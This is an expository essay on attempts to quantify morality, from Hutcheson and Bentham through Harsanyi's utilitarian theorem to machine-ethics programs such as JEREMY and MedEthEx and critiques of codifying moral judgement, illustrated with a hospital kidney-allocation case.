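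Hutcheson admitted that applying mathematics to morals might look "extravagant and wild" at first. He removed the equations from the fourth edition in 1738, explaining in the preface that they had come to seem useless to him and that some readers disliked them. *Editing Hutcheson's Inquiry* (Fehige, 2005) traces significant changes in the later editions to objections from his contemporaries. But Hutcheson still said in words that virtue rose with the good people did and fell as their ability increased, so he still needed a way to measure both.

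### Reid's objection

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid attacked this weakness in a paper that the Royal Society heard on 3 November 1748. Reid, in *An Essay on Quantity*, argued that mathematics applies only to what people can measure, and not to everything that comes in degrees. Pain comes in degrees, but there is no standard pain, as there is a standard foot, that would let everyone tell whether another pain is greater by a half or by a fifth. If there were, patients could report the quantity of their pain as easily as the time it began. (Patients now often rate their pain from 0 to 10, but this doesn't establish that a 6 is twice as much pain as a 3.)

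Reid accepted that some quantities can be measured only through others. He called length a proper quantity, because people measure lengths by other lengths, and speed an improper one. People can see that one body moves faster than another, but "twice as fast" has no meaning until they agree to measure speed by the distance covered in a given time. On his account, something that has degrees can be treated mathematically in this way if each degree corresponds to a definite amount of a proper quantity.

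He knew of no such partner for pleasure, wisdom or virtue, and doubted that anyone would find one. Until someone did, he thought, measuring virtue by ratios was only "to ring Changes upon Words". If someone put the porter's ability at 4 instead of 2, his calculated benevolence would halve, and no one could tell by observation which figure was right.

Reid drew a comparison with a dispute in physics over the force of a moving body. Newton's followers held that this force is proportional to the body's velocity, and Leibniz's followers held that it is proportional to the square of the velocity. Both sides agreed that a faster body has more force, but Reid thought no experiment could settle how much more, because the two sides had given the same name to different quantities.

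The 1823 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica still made Reid's main point. By then, Jeremy Bentham had been telling readers for over thirty years that legislators should add up pleasures and pains.

### Bentham's seven dimensions

Bentham, an English philosopher and legal reformer, wanted to measure feelings rather than virtue. Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), reasoned that pleasures and pains are the instruments a legislator works with, so he needs to understand their force. Bentham listed seven dimensions:

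- *Intensity*: how strong the feeling is.
- *Duration*: how long it lasts.
- *Certainty*: how likely it is to occur.
- *Propinquity*: how soon it will come.
- *Fecundity*: how likely it is to lead to more feelings of the same kind.
- *Purity*: how likely it is not to lead to feelings of the opposite kind.
- *Extent*: how many people it affects.

The University of Idaho's *Bentham 1748-1832* notes that fecundity and purity are properties of actions rather than of feelings. To judge an action, Bentham would add up the pleasures it brings one person and subtract the pains, do the same for everyone else it affects, and add the results.

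Suppose the hospital tries this with the kidney, and makes the following guesses about how much a transplant would improve each patient's life:

| Patient | Gain per year | Years | Chance of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur | 6 | 10 | 0.7 | 42 |
| Beth | 4 | 12 | 0.9 | 43.2 |
| Carla | 3 | 20 | 0.8 | 48 |

These figures cover intensity, duration and certainty. Propinquity makes no difference if the operation would be on the same day for all three. For purity, the hospital might subtract 2 units for the pain of surgery, leaving Arthur with 40, Beth with 41.2 and Carla with 46.

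Carla's lead so far is fragile. If Arthur gained 7 units a year instead of 6, he would lead her by 47 to 46. Nobody can tell whether the right figure is 6 or 7, because nobody has defined the unit. The decimals make the guesses look more exact than they are.

Extent then adds the effects on the patients' families. Suppose Carla has two small children, and her recovery would give each of them an extra unit a year for ten years. With a 0.8 chance of success, this adds 16 units and brings Carla's total to 62. The committee had wondered whether to count the children's care at all. Bentham's principles require counting it, because he included everyone an action affects. This definite moral answer comes from his choice of dimensions, not from the arithmetic, and patients without children might well reject it.

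Bentham wanted people to keep the procedure in view, though he did not expect them to go through all of it before every moral judgement or every law. He thought that the closer they came to it, the more exact their judgements would be. In a manuscript he conceded that adding up the happiness of different people was, strictly speaking, a fiction, like adding twenty apples to twenty pears, but he thought political reasoning could not proceed without it.

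Others have taken the arithmetic more literally. Around 1990, officials in Oregon used estimates of cost and benefit to rank medical treatments, and Michael and Susan Anderson later turned a version of Bentham's sum into a computer program.

### Edgeworth's unit of pleasure

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth tried to provide the missing unit of pleasure. Psychologists were then studying the smallest differences that people can notice, for instance between two weights. Edgeworth's unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive. He assumed that all such increases are equal, whoever feels them and whatever the pleasure is, and acknowledged that this was a first principle that no one could prove.

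He also imagined a *hedonimeter*, a perfect instrument that would continuously record how much pleasure a person feels. He pictured its needle flickering with the passions, holding steady during intellectual work and sometimes staying near zero for hours. A person's happiness over a period is then the area under the curve of these readings. For example, an hour at a pleasure level of 4 and two hours at a level of 1 come to 6 units. Adding up everyone's areas gives the happiness of the society.

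Even with a working hedonimeter, it would be unclear whether a unit of pleasure is the same size for different people. Suppose Arthur and Beth both go from despair to contentment, and Arthur notices twenty steps on the way while Beth notices forty. By Edgeworth's rule, Beth has gained twice as much. But she may only be better at telling her feelings apart, just as someone with sharp hearing notices more steps in a radio's volume without hearing the loudest setting as any louder.

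Edgeworth thought that people differ in their capacity for happiness, so the greatest total might require unequal shares. He used this to partly justify the privileges of talent, birth and the male sex. He had no measurements to show that these groups had a greater capacity, so his calculation relied on his own opinions.

### A scale made from gambles

In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could test a claim like "Carla would gain more than Arthur". He told of an official in India who tried to explain Bentham's principles to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for this view, but he did not think he could refute it scientifically. Many economists decided to stop using amounts of pleasure and work only with each person's ranking of the options.

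Numerical measurement of utility returned in the 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a scale from people's preferences between gambles. Suppose a working kidney, Arthur's best outcome, has the value 1, and death on the waiting list, his worst, has the value 0. To find the value of life on dialysis, we ask him to compare it with a gamble between the other two. If he is indifferent between dialysis for certain and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the kidney and a 0.4 chance of death, dialysis has a utility of 0.6 for him.

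This works only if his preferences meet three conditions. He must be able to rank all gambles consistently. If he prefers one gamble to another, a small enough change in the odds must not reverse that preference. His preferences must also satisfy *independence*, which means that if he prefers X to Y, he must prefer a gamble that gives him X on heads to one that gives him Y on heads, as long as tails brings the same result in both. When these conditions hold, he always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

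Reid accepted that people can measure chances by numbers, and in this method each degree of preference corresponds to a definite chance. But the zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Arthur's utilities could just as well run from 0 to 100, and the procedure provides no way to compare them with Carla's.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the Hungarian-born economist John Harsanyi used such scales to argue for a sum of utilities without assuming one. His theorem, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, has three premises:

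- *Individual rationality*: each person's preferences between gambles meet the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern.
- *Social rationality*: the preferences that a moral judge forms on behalf of society meet these conditions too.
- *Agreement*: if every person is indifferent between two prospects, the judge is also indifferent between them.

It follows that the judge must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

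W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

W is the value for society, U₁ is the first person's utility, and a₁ is the weight given to it. A constant may be added, but it does not affect the ranking. If the judge also sides with anyone who has a preference that nobody opposes, all the weights are positive. The result is surprising because the premises do not mention happiness or addition.

The main idea of the proof needs only Arthur, Carla and two coins. Suppose for a moment that there might be two kidneys. Each patient has a utility of 1 with a kidney and 0 without. The judge gives the value 0 to the outcome in which neither gets one, *a* to the outcome in which only Arthur does, and *c* to the outcome in which only Carla does. The value of giving kidneys to both is still unknown. Now compare two lotteries:

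- *Split coin*: on heads only Arthur gets a kidney, and on tails only Carla does.
- *Shared coin*: on heads both get a kidney, and on tails neither does.

Arthur and Carla each have a 50% chance of a kidney under either coin, so both are indifferent between the coins. The judge must be indifferent too, by the agreement premise. The value of a lottery is the average value of its possible results, by social rationality. The split coin is therefore worth (*a* + *c*) / 2, and the shared coin is worth half the value of giving kidneys to both. Since the two lotteries have equal value, giving kidneys to both must be worth *a* + *c*. The same reasoning with other odds and more people leads to the general formula. Harsanyi's proof assumed that suitable outcomes exist, but later mathematicians proved the theorem without this assumption.

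People who care about equality may already object to the proof at the coin step. The shared coin always leaves the patients equally well off, while the split coin always leaves one better off than the other. A judge could prefer the shared coin for that reason, but the agreement premise, which looks uncontroversial, rules this out because neither patient has a preference between the coins.

The theorem does not settle the actual case either. With one kidney and utilities of 0 and 1, the value of giving the kidney to Arthur, Beth or Carla equals the weight assigned to that person's utility. The premises do not determine which weight is largest, so the hospital must still choose the weights, just as it had to decide how many points to give for youth.

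### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the American economist Peter Diamond challenged the premise of social rationality. Suppose Arthur and Carla have equal weights and only one kidney is available. The hospital can give it to Arthur outright or toss a coin. Giving it to Arthur has a value of 1, and so does the coin toss (½ × 1 + ½ × 1). A judge who follows Harsanyi's formula must therefore be indifferent, but Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Carla a fair chance.

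The conflict is general. An average can never be higher than the highest number in it, so a judge who maximises W never has a reason to prefer a lottery to its best result. Diamond accepted the independence condition for an individual's choices but not for society's.

Harsanyi replied in a 1975 paper whose title asked whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". He argued that people who act on behalf of others should meet higher standards of rationality than in their private affairs.

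A practical puzzle also seems to favour him. Suppose the committee tosses the coin and Arthur wins. If tossing a coin is better than simply giving Arthur the kidney, the committee should toss again every time he wins. The economist Mark Machina answered this in 1989 by describing a mother who has one treat and two children. She tosses a coin, the loser asks her to toss again, and she tells him that he has had his chance. Her answer seems sensible, and Carla could hardly complain if the committee gave her the same answer.

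The mother's answer suggests a way to keep the theorem, an approach the philosopher John Broome developed. If it is bad for Carla to be passed over without a chance, then "Arthur gets the kidney after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Arthur gets the kidney without one". The judge can give the fair outcome a higher value without breaking the independence condition. But someone has to decide how much fairness is worth. And if people may redescribe the outcomes whenever the formula gives an unwelcome answer, the condition no longer rules anything out.

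### Do the numbers measure welfare?

In the 1970s, the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised a different doubt, which the economist John Weymark developed in 1991. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers represent preferences between gambles, and they may not measure how well off people are, which is what utilitarians want to add up.

Suppose that welfare has a scale of its own, on which three outcomes are worth 0, 25 and 100 to Beth. She is cautious, and is indifferent between 25 for certain and a coin toss between 0 and 100. Her utilities for the three outcomes could then be 0, 5 and 10, which are the square roots of the welfare figures. Suppose that the same is true of Carla, and compare two policies:

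| Policy | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Beth and Carla each get 25 | 50 | 10 |
| One gets 100, the other 0 | 100 | 10 |

Someone who adds up welfare, as Bentham wanted, must choose the unequal policy, but the two policies are equally good under Harsanyi's formula with equal weights. The theorem therefore supports utilitarianism only if utility rises in proportion to welfare. Otherwise, the sum shows only that von Neumann and Morgenstern's way of assigning numbers to preferences is convenient for averaging.

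Harsanyi denied that the numbers reflect a taste for or against gambling, because the conditions on preferences exclude the thrill or dread of the gamble. He thought the risks people will take for something show how important it is to them. On his view, if Beth will give up a certain 25 only for at least an even chance of 100, then the first 25 matters as much to her as the next 75, and her utilities of 5 and 10 correctly measure her welfare.

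This reply appeals to anyone who, like Reid, wonders what "25 units of welfare" means. It is less convincing to someone who thinks a person can value all the units equally and still be cautious about losing them. Beth's choices can't settle this, because they are the same on both descriptions. The dispute resembles the one over velocity and its square, except that here the answer determines which policy is better. A person could fully understand Harsanyi's theorem, accept every premise and still reject his reading of the numbers.

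### Comparing one person with another

Even if utility measures each person's welfare, the weights depend on comparisons between people. If someone multiplies all of Carla's utilities by ten and divides her weight by ten, the judge's ranking stays the same. So "equal weights" has no meaning until the scales have a common unit.

One simple remedy is to have everyone's scale run from 0 for not getting a kidney to 1 for getting one. But this treats a patient who manages fairly well on dialysis as having as much at stake as a patient who is dying, which is unfair to the dying patient.

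Harsanyi thought that people compare utilities in everyday life, for example when they decide which of two friends would enjoy a present more. They do it by imagining themselves in the other person's position, with that person's tastes. He justified this by assuming that the same basic psychological laws govern everyone. If two people are alike in everything anyone can observe, it is bad scientific method to suppose that one of them feels ten times as much. This is a good reply to Robbins's Brahmin, who offered no evidence for his superior capacity. It helps less with Arthur and Carla, who differ in age, health and family, because the committee must first work out how much those differences matter.

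To obtain equal weights, Harsanyi proposed a thought experiment, which he first published in 1953. The judge imagines having an equal chance of being each person in society, with that person's circumstances and tastes. A rational judge will then choose the policy with the highest average utility:

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

With a fixed number of people, the average gives the same ranking as the total. When the number varies, the two rankings can differ, and both lead to paradoxes. The judge can't favour Arthur for being a friend or mark Carla down for having no job, because the judge might turn out to be either of them.

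The judge still has to compare being Arthur with a kidney to being Carla with one. Harsanyi expected well-informed judges to agree on this, because they would know what causes each patient's preferences. Broome objected in 1993 that knowing the causes of people's preferences does not make everyone prefer the same life. Two committee members may both understand the patients thoroughly, yet one may prefer Arthur's quiet retirement and the other Carla's years with her children. They will put different numbers into the formula, even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

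## Machines as impartial moral reasoners

The judge in Harsanyi's thought experiment knows every patient's circumstances and tastes and favours no one. No hospital committee can be that well informed and impartial, but some researchers in machine ethics think a computer could come closer. They think a program could apply a moral principle more faithfully than people do, whichever principle is right.

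### Why a machine might judge better

People often fall short of principles they sincerely hold. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) attribute this to missing information, distorted judgement and weak will. A shopper who cares about animals may choose eggs by the picture on the box because he has no time to find out how the hens live. Someone who believes in equality may still have racist intuitions that distort his judgements. Governments are inconsistent too. In the 1990s, outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, although they cause more illness and death.

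None of this need affect a program. It applies the same rule to the last file of the day as to the first, it has no cousin on the waiting list, and it gains nothing from the verdict. Nor does a program that runs a stated formula choose its answer first and look for reasons afterwards. (Language models, which don't run a stated formula, are a different case.)

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have defended this view since the early 2000s. Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot Be Good*, argue that people get carried away by emotion and favour themselves and those close to them, while a properly trained machine could be impartial. They add that it could detect people's feelings and take them into account without having feelings itself.

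In an interview in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson objected to modelling machines on human behaviour because "we are not ideal beings". The interviewers asked whether she and Michael Anderson belonged with Leibniz and others who took thought to be calculation. He called that a bit of a stretch. She said that ethics was computable in principle, but she was not sure about artistic ideas.

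Others have made bolder claims. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, quote the computer scientist James Gips, who wrote in 1994 that few humans live flawlessly "as moral saints", but a robot could. They also quote the philosopher Eric Dietrich, who wrote in 2001 that humans are "genetically hardwired to be immoral". He suggested that we leave the planet to machines, which would be a vast improvement on us, though not perfect.

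Gips and Dietrich conclude rather quickly that machines without human faults would be virtuous. A kitchen timer has no prejudices or selfish desires either, but that does not make it virtuous. To judge well, a machine also needs good principles, which somebody has to supply.

### Bentham as a program

The Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen began with Bentham, whose theory already looked like a set of instructions. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes their program JEREMY. The user enters each possible action and each person it would affect. For every person, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three levels of likelihood. The program converts the pleasure into 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the likelihood into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds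 up the results for each action and recommends the action with the highest total.

Suppose the hospital enters the transplant as very likely to be very pleasurable for each of its three patients. Arthur, Beth and Carla each score 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and JEREMY presents the three choices as equally right. If someone then includes Carla's two children, for whom her recovery would very likely be somewhat pleasurable, each child adds 0.8, making her transplant the highest-scoring choice at 3.2. The program has no separate entry for duration, so twenty good years count for no more than ten unless the user raises the level of pleasure.

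Anderson and colleagues thought that an ideal version of JEREMY might follow Bentham's theory better than people do, because it would do the arithmetic strictly, be impartial and consider every possible action. They added that this assumes it has the same data a person would need. This condition matters because, if a user leaves out Carla's children, the result will be a three-way tie even though the arithmetic is correct.

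JEREMY's makers wanted an ethical theory that was consistent, complete and practical, and that agreed with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They gave up on Bentham's theory because it failed the last requirement. It met the other three, but most ethicists believe that it could allow someone to kill one unimportant person to save five important ones. JEREMY therefore failed because it conflicted with human judgement, although its makers hoped that machines would improve on that judgement.

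### Eighteen refusals of treatment

The Andersons turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, returning favours and avoiding harm. Each is a *prima facie duty*, which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. In their 2009 article *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons give the example of someone who has promised to clear his parents' gutters today. A friend to whom he owes a favour then rings to say that her car has broken down.

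Ross's only advice for such conflicts was to use intuition. The Andersons objected that people may have no intuition about a case, or conflicting ones, and that they tend to favour whichever duty suits them. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer ran into the same difficulty when he tried to base ethics on logic. In *Rational Ethics* (2017), he proposes rules such as "do not lie" and "treat others fairly", and tells people to rank the rules by relevance when they conflict, but this ranking is the step Ross had left to intuition.

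The Andersons wanted a computer to work out the ranking from examples. Their medical program, MedEthEx, deals with a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused the treatment a doctor recommended. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties are at stake: respect for the patient's autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing or allowing harm) and beneficence (doing good). Each option gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction.

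For example, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The drug would probably prevent complications, which are unlikely to be severe, and he understands the consequences. In the order autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence, the scores are:

- Accept his decision: +2, −1, −1
- Try again: −1, +1, +1

Accepting gets +2 for autonomy because his decision is fully autonomous. If he had misunderstood his situation or someone had pressured him, it would get only +1. Trying again always gets −1 for autonomy. The possible harm has three levels (none, some or severe), and so does the possible loss of benefit. With two levels of autonomy, this makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

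The Andersons gave the program the right answers to four of them:

| What the patient refuses, and why | Accept | Try again | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, for religious reasons | +2, −2, −2 | −1, +2, +2 | Accept |
| A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about it | +1, 0, −1 | −1, 0, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he has persuaded himself that he has no cancer | +1, −1, −1 | −1, +1, +1 | Try again |
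| Safe surgery for a large growth on his face, apparently because of depression | +1, 0, −2 | −1, 0, +2 | Try again |

The program then searched for rules that fit all four answers and none of their opposites. Each rule sets minimum differences between the scores of the two options. Under one rule, an option is preferable if it scores at least 3 points higher on autonomy, whatever its other scores. Only accepting a fully autonomous refusal can produce a 3-point advantage (2 minus −1), so this rule determines the answer in nine of the 18 cases, including the milder antibiotic case.

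Another rule, which decides six more cases, selects an option that is at least 1 point better on nonmaleficence and at most 2 points worse on autonomy. Two more rules decide the last three cases, in which the refusal is not fully autonomous and no harm is at stake. In words, the principle is that a doctor should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all or severely violate beneficence. According to the Andersons, the principle gives the correct answer in all 14 remaining cases.

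A points system like the hospital's could not give the right answer in both the chemotherapy and antibiotic cases with the same scores. In the chemotherapy case, trying again is 2 points better on each of the other two duties and 2 points worse on autonomy. The right answer is to try again, so any fixed weights must make those gains outweigh the loss. In the life-saving antibiotic case, the gains are twice as large, while the loss of autonomy is only 3 points. A weighted sum would favour trying again even more strongly, but the right answer is to accept. Anderson and colleagues had said that simple weights could not express how the duties are related, and on this scale they were right. Giving full autonomy a much higher score could fix the points system, but choosing that score would be another moral decision.

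The Andersons believe that nobody had explicitly stated this principle before, and they offer it as evidence that machines can discover useful principles in ethics. The principle clearly summarizes what ethicists think, but a person could probably have found the pattern in 18 cases by hand. The Andersons also say that it supports Ross's view that harming people is worse than failing to help them. This support isn't independent, because the program learned from the answers of ethicists who may already have shared that view.

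### Where the human judgement went

The right answers came from the work of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. People also have to score each new case, and a difference of one point can change the program's advice. The Andersons hold that a decision is not fully autonomous if an irrational fear lies behind it. Suppose a doctor thinks the religious patient is refusing the milder antibiotic out of such a fear, so she scores accepting his refusal at +1 for autonomy instead of +2. His case then has the same scores as the chemotherapy case, and the program recommends trying again. The program treats cases with equal scores the same way, but its advice here depends on the doctor's opinion of religion.

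Anderson and colleagues expected users to need help with scoring. They designed an interface that asks questions about the case and works out the scores from the replies. This should make different doctors' scores more alike, and it gives more of the work to the ethicists whose knowledge went into the questions. The human decisions are now spread over several stages:

| Decision | Who makes it | When |
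|---|---|---|
| Which duties count, and on what scale | Ethicists and designers | Before training |
| The right answers to sample cases | Ethicists | Before training |
| How conflicting duties compare | The program, from those answers | During training |
| How a particular refusal scores | The doctor, with the program's questions | In each case |
| Which option to recommend | The program | In each case |
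| Whether to follow the recommendation | The doctor | In each case |

The program takes over one of the doctor's judgements, how to weigh the duties for a particular patient. This is a gain, even though the program only advises and the doctor can overrule it. If she finds the patient irritating or wants to go home, she can no longer decide that autonomy matters more today without going against the advice. She can still skew the scores, but a colleague can check a score more easily than a general impression.

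The Andersons later put a similar principle into Nao, a humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. An overseer, usually a physician, enters the greatest harm that could follow from missing the medicine, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how long it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to disappear. As time passes, the robot recalculates the scores and reminds the patient once the principle favours doing so. It emails the overseer only if the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

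Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, count learning such a rule as significant ethical reasoning, but not offering insulin whenever a patient's blood sugar reaches a set level. Nao, however, learned its rule while its designers were preparing the software. At the bedside, the robot applies the finished rule to numbers that came from the overseer.

The method also needs cases on which ethicists agree. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, point out that people don't all become experts in ethics by making ethical decisions every day. They chose medical ethics partly because it has more consensus than other areas, and in the 2009 article they write that machines should probably not act where ethicists disagree. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the machine's impartiality available mainly where people need it least. If ethicists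 disagree about whether Arthur's wait should outweigh Carla's youth, the machine can't give the hospital a verdict.

A consensus can also be wrong. The Andersons note, as an example of moral progress, that people now generally accept that slavery is wrong, though they once did not. A program that learned from the earlier consensus might have learned to defend slavery. The Andersons would reply that any framework must allow for updates, but these updates have to come from people who disagree with the program.

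In the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, Susan Anderson said that she used to oppose autonomous machines wherever lives were at stake, but now supports driverless cars because she expects them to kill fewer people than human drivers do. To win acceptance for them, she would ask the public what the cars should do when someone may die, and adopt the majority's view. She considers this consistent with her belief that only humans should make life-and-death decisions, because humans would have set the cars' rules.

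### An adviser built on the user's principles

Giubilini and Savulescu need less consensus because they would let each user choose the principles. Their proposed *artificial moral advisor* is software that would take a person's moral criteria, gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best meets those criteria. A simple version already exists in an app that finds restaurants serving vegan or vegetarian food or humanely raised meat. The full version could also ask users what they think is right in various situations and work out rules from their answers.

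They took the design from the *ideal observer*, an imagined judge who is fully informed, impartial, consistent and dispassionate. The American philosopher Roderick Firth used this figure to explain what moral statements mean. On his theory, to call an act right is roughly to say that such an observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with approval. His observer has six features, which Giubilini and Savulescu adapt:

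- *Omniscient*: it knows every non-moral fact. The adviser collects only the facts that the user's principles make relevant.
- *Omnipercipient*: it can picture and use all these facts at once. The adviser can handle far more of them than a person can.
- *Disinterested*: it favours nobody in particular. The adviser doesn't either, unless its user tells it to.
- *Dispassionate*: emotions do not affect it. The adviser has none, though it might recommend compassion or anger.
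- *Consistent*: it does not contradict itself. The adviser gives the same advice whenever the criteria, the relevant facts and the request are the same.
- *Normal*: in other respects it is like an average person. The adviser is not, but the person who uses it is.

Some critics had dismissed Firth's theory because no human being could be the ideal observer it describes. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that a person with the right software could come closer. But their software adviser lacks the absoluteness that made Firth's observer an authority. The observer's verdict does not depend on who asks, while the adviser's always takes the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

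Suppose two members of the kidney committee each have an adviser. One member cares most about time spent waiting, so her adviser always recommends Arthur. The other cares most about years of life gained, so his adviser always recommends Carla. Both members now follow their own principles more faithfully, but they are no closer to agreeing.

An adviser that applied any principle its user chose would also help a psychopath. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore want a group of moral experts to install "moral filters" so that the software never recommends, for example, killing or stealing. They admit that it would then be unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is permissible, such as stealing to save someone from starvation. As with the Andersons' program, experts make the moral judgements in advance.

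The adviser may be most useful when people dislike what it recommends. A user who enters utilitarian principles may learn that he ought to give away half his income. He might decide to give a third, adopt a milder principle, or conclude that he is not a utilitarian. Giubilini and Savulescu see this as progress towards *reflective equilibrium*, the state reached by adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit each other. The user learns what his principle implies, but he still has to judge whether to change the principle or his behaviour.

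### Revising the formula

The Andersons' method also compares principles with cases, and it can expose gaps in the scoring. If ethicists give different answers to two cases with identical scores, the Andersons conclude that the cases must differ in some feature that nobody has yet named, or that the scale is too coarse. The ethicists may instead have misjudged one of the cases. The program can detect the conflict, but it can't determine which explanation is right.

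In 2022 a group of 20 researchers, including Awad, Levine and the Andersons, proposed doing this on a much larger scale. *Computational ethics* describes a computational version of reflective equilibrium. Researchers first *formalise* moral principles as logic, equations or code. They then *evaluate* the results against moral intuitions measured in representative samples of experts and the public. Where a principle and an intuition conflict, people must change one of them and run the comparison again.

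One of their examples concerns kidney donation. A program might first maximise the number of transplants, but several solutions may achieve the same number while helping different patients. Suppose the designers break these ties by favouring patients in better general health. An evaluation might then show that poorer patients lose out, because poverty has left them with more illnesses. The designers would then adjust the rule and test it again. The same kind of test might have revealed that Arthur's district refers its patients three years late, if somebody had thought to compare districts.

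Awad and colleagues do not expect the process to be easy, because removing one inconsistency can create another and there are too many possible cases to test them all. People also disagree about which intuitions should count. A German commission, set up in 2016 to consider rules for driverless cars, ruled out using victims' ages to decide whom to save, but surveys found that the public would usually spare the young over the old. The researchers leave open how designers should resolve such conflicts, but suggest starting with points of agreement.

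They also consider following what the public would think without ignorance, confusion, excessive emotion or bias. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose such a method and use kidney allocation as a test case. As Awad and colleagues describe it, researchers first ask people which features of a patient are morally relevant, such as urgency, and which are not, such as race. They then ask people to choose between pairs of patients, train a system to learn how much weight each feature has in those choices, and adjust it towards what unbiased people would choose.

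This is a practical way to approximate an ideal observer using ordinary people. But someone must still decide whether a preference for younger patients is a bias to correct.

### Should anyone build moral reasoners?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject the usual reasons for building machines that reason about ethics, and they call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly do so. They argue that such robots are not inevitable, because a machine can work in a life-and-death setting without making moral decisions. For example, the Corti system listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and alerts the operator, who remains in charge. To prevent harm, engineers can make machines safe or limit where people use them, as they do with lawnmowers, without programming them to reason about ethics.

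This is persuasive for lawnmowers, but less so for a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. Its designers have to decide when a reminder becomes nagging, and they can't solve that problem by adding a safety guard. Awad and colleagues reply that a shortage of human carers will bring more robots into hospitals and nursing homes, where they will face moral trade-offs. If robots that can reason about these trade-offs do less harm and protect patients' autonomy better, that is a reason to try to build them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that the robot should leave serious cases to a person, as Nao does when it emails its overseer, but someone would still have to write a rule for when to send the email.

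They have deeper objections to the claim that machines would reason better than people. Calling a machine's moral reasoning better requires a standard of moral truth, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one and whether we could know it. If a machine announced a new moral truth, we would have to take it on faith. Consistency is valuable only if we already know the right answers, yet people want moral machines partly because they can't foresee every situation. Not everyone would agree that a driverless car should drive off a cliff and kill its one passenger to save five people in another car, and making that choice every time would not show that it was right.

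The demand for a complete standard seems too strong, though. A committee that gives different answers to identical files has made at least one mistake, even if nobody knows which answer was right. Giubilini and Savulescu can also measure improvement by the user's own principles, and the Andersons can measure it by the consensus of ethicists in a narrow field. These standards give meaning to the claim that a machine reasons better in some respect, but they do not support Gips's hope for a robot saint, because the user's principles or the ethicists' consensus may be wrong.

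Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that moral judgement may need emotions, which machines lack, and that people who leave moral reasoning to machines may lose the skill. Awad and colleagues concede that this loss of skill is a danger. Someone who agrees with Aristotle that practising moral judgement is part of a good life would have a reason to refuse even an excellent machine adviser.

Cave and colleagues suggest a more modest aim. Societies often act together without agreeing on moral truth, because people accept courts, votes and public consultations as fair ways to settle disputes. A machine could apply the compromise they reach more evenly than officials do. If the hospital's patients and staff voted for four points for youth, a program would give them to every patient under forty. Arthur might accept the result as legitimate and still think, without any error of reasoning, that the majority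 had chosen the wrong number.

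## The view that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules

When Arthur says that the majority chose the wrong number, he assumes that some other number would be right, which a long tradition in philosophy denies. Its defenders think that no points system or more elaborate formula could give a verdict in every case without ever giving a wrong one. This view is called *uncodifiability*, the claim that no finite set of rules captures what a person of good judgement knows. If this is true, better axioms or fairer weights would not achieve the Cartesian dream, because morality cannot be written down as a formula.

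### Aristotle on exactness

Aristotle thought that an educated person expects only as much exactness as the subject allows. Near the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he wrote that demanding proofs from an orator is as foolish as accepting merely plausible arguments from a mathematician. Courage and wealth are good things, but some people have died because of them, so generalisations about how to live hold only "for the most part". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) quotes his remark that "judgment depends on perception".

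Aristotle accepted rules, but in a chapter on equity (V.10) he pointed out that lawgivers have to write in general terms, so eventually a case comes up that the general wording gets wrong. A good judge then corrects the law by asking what the lawgiver would have said if he had been there.

Someone who believes in formulas will want to add the judge's correction to the law. After enough corrections, the law might have no gaps left.

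### McDowell's argument

The philosopher John McDowell denied that moral judgement could be reduced to rules. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he began with what a kind person knows. Such a person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and McDowell thought the virtue simply is this sensitivity. But a kind person must also see when fairness matters more. Sometimes an act will upset one person but another has a right to it, and anyone who cared only about sparing feelings would then do the wrong thing. McDowell concluded that the virtues are all parts of a single ability to see what a situation requires.

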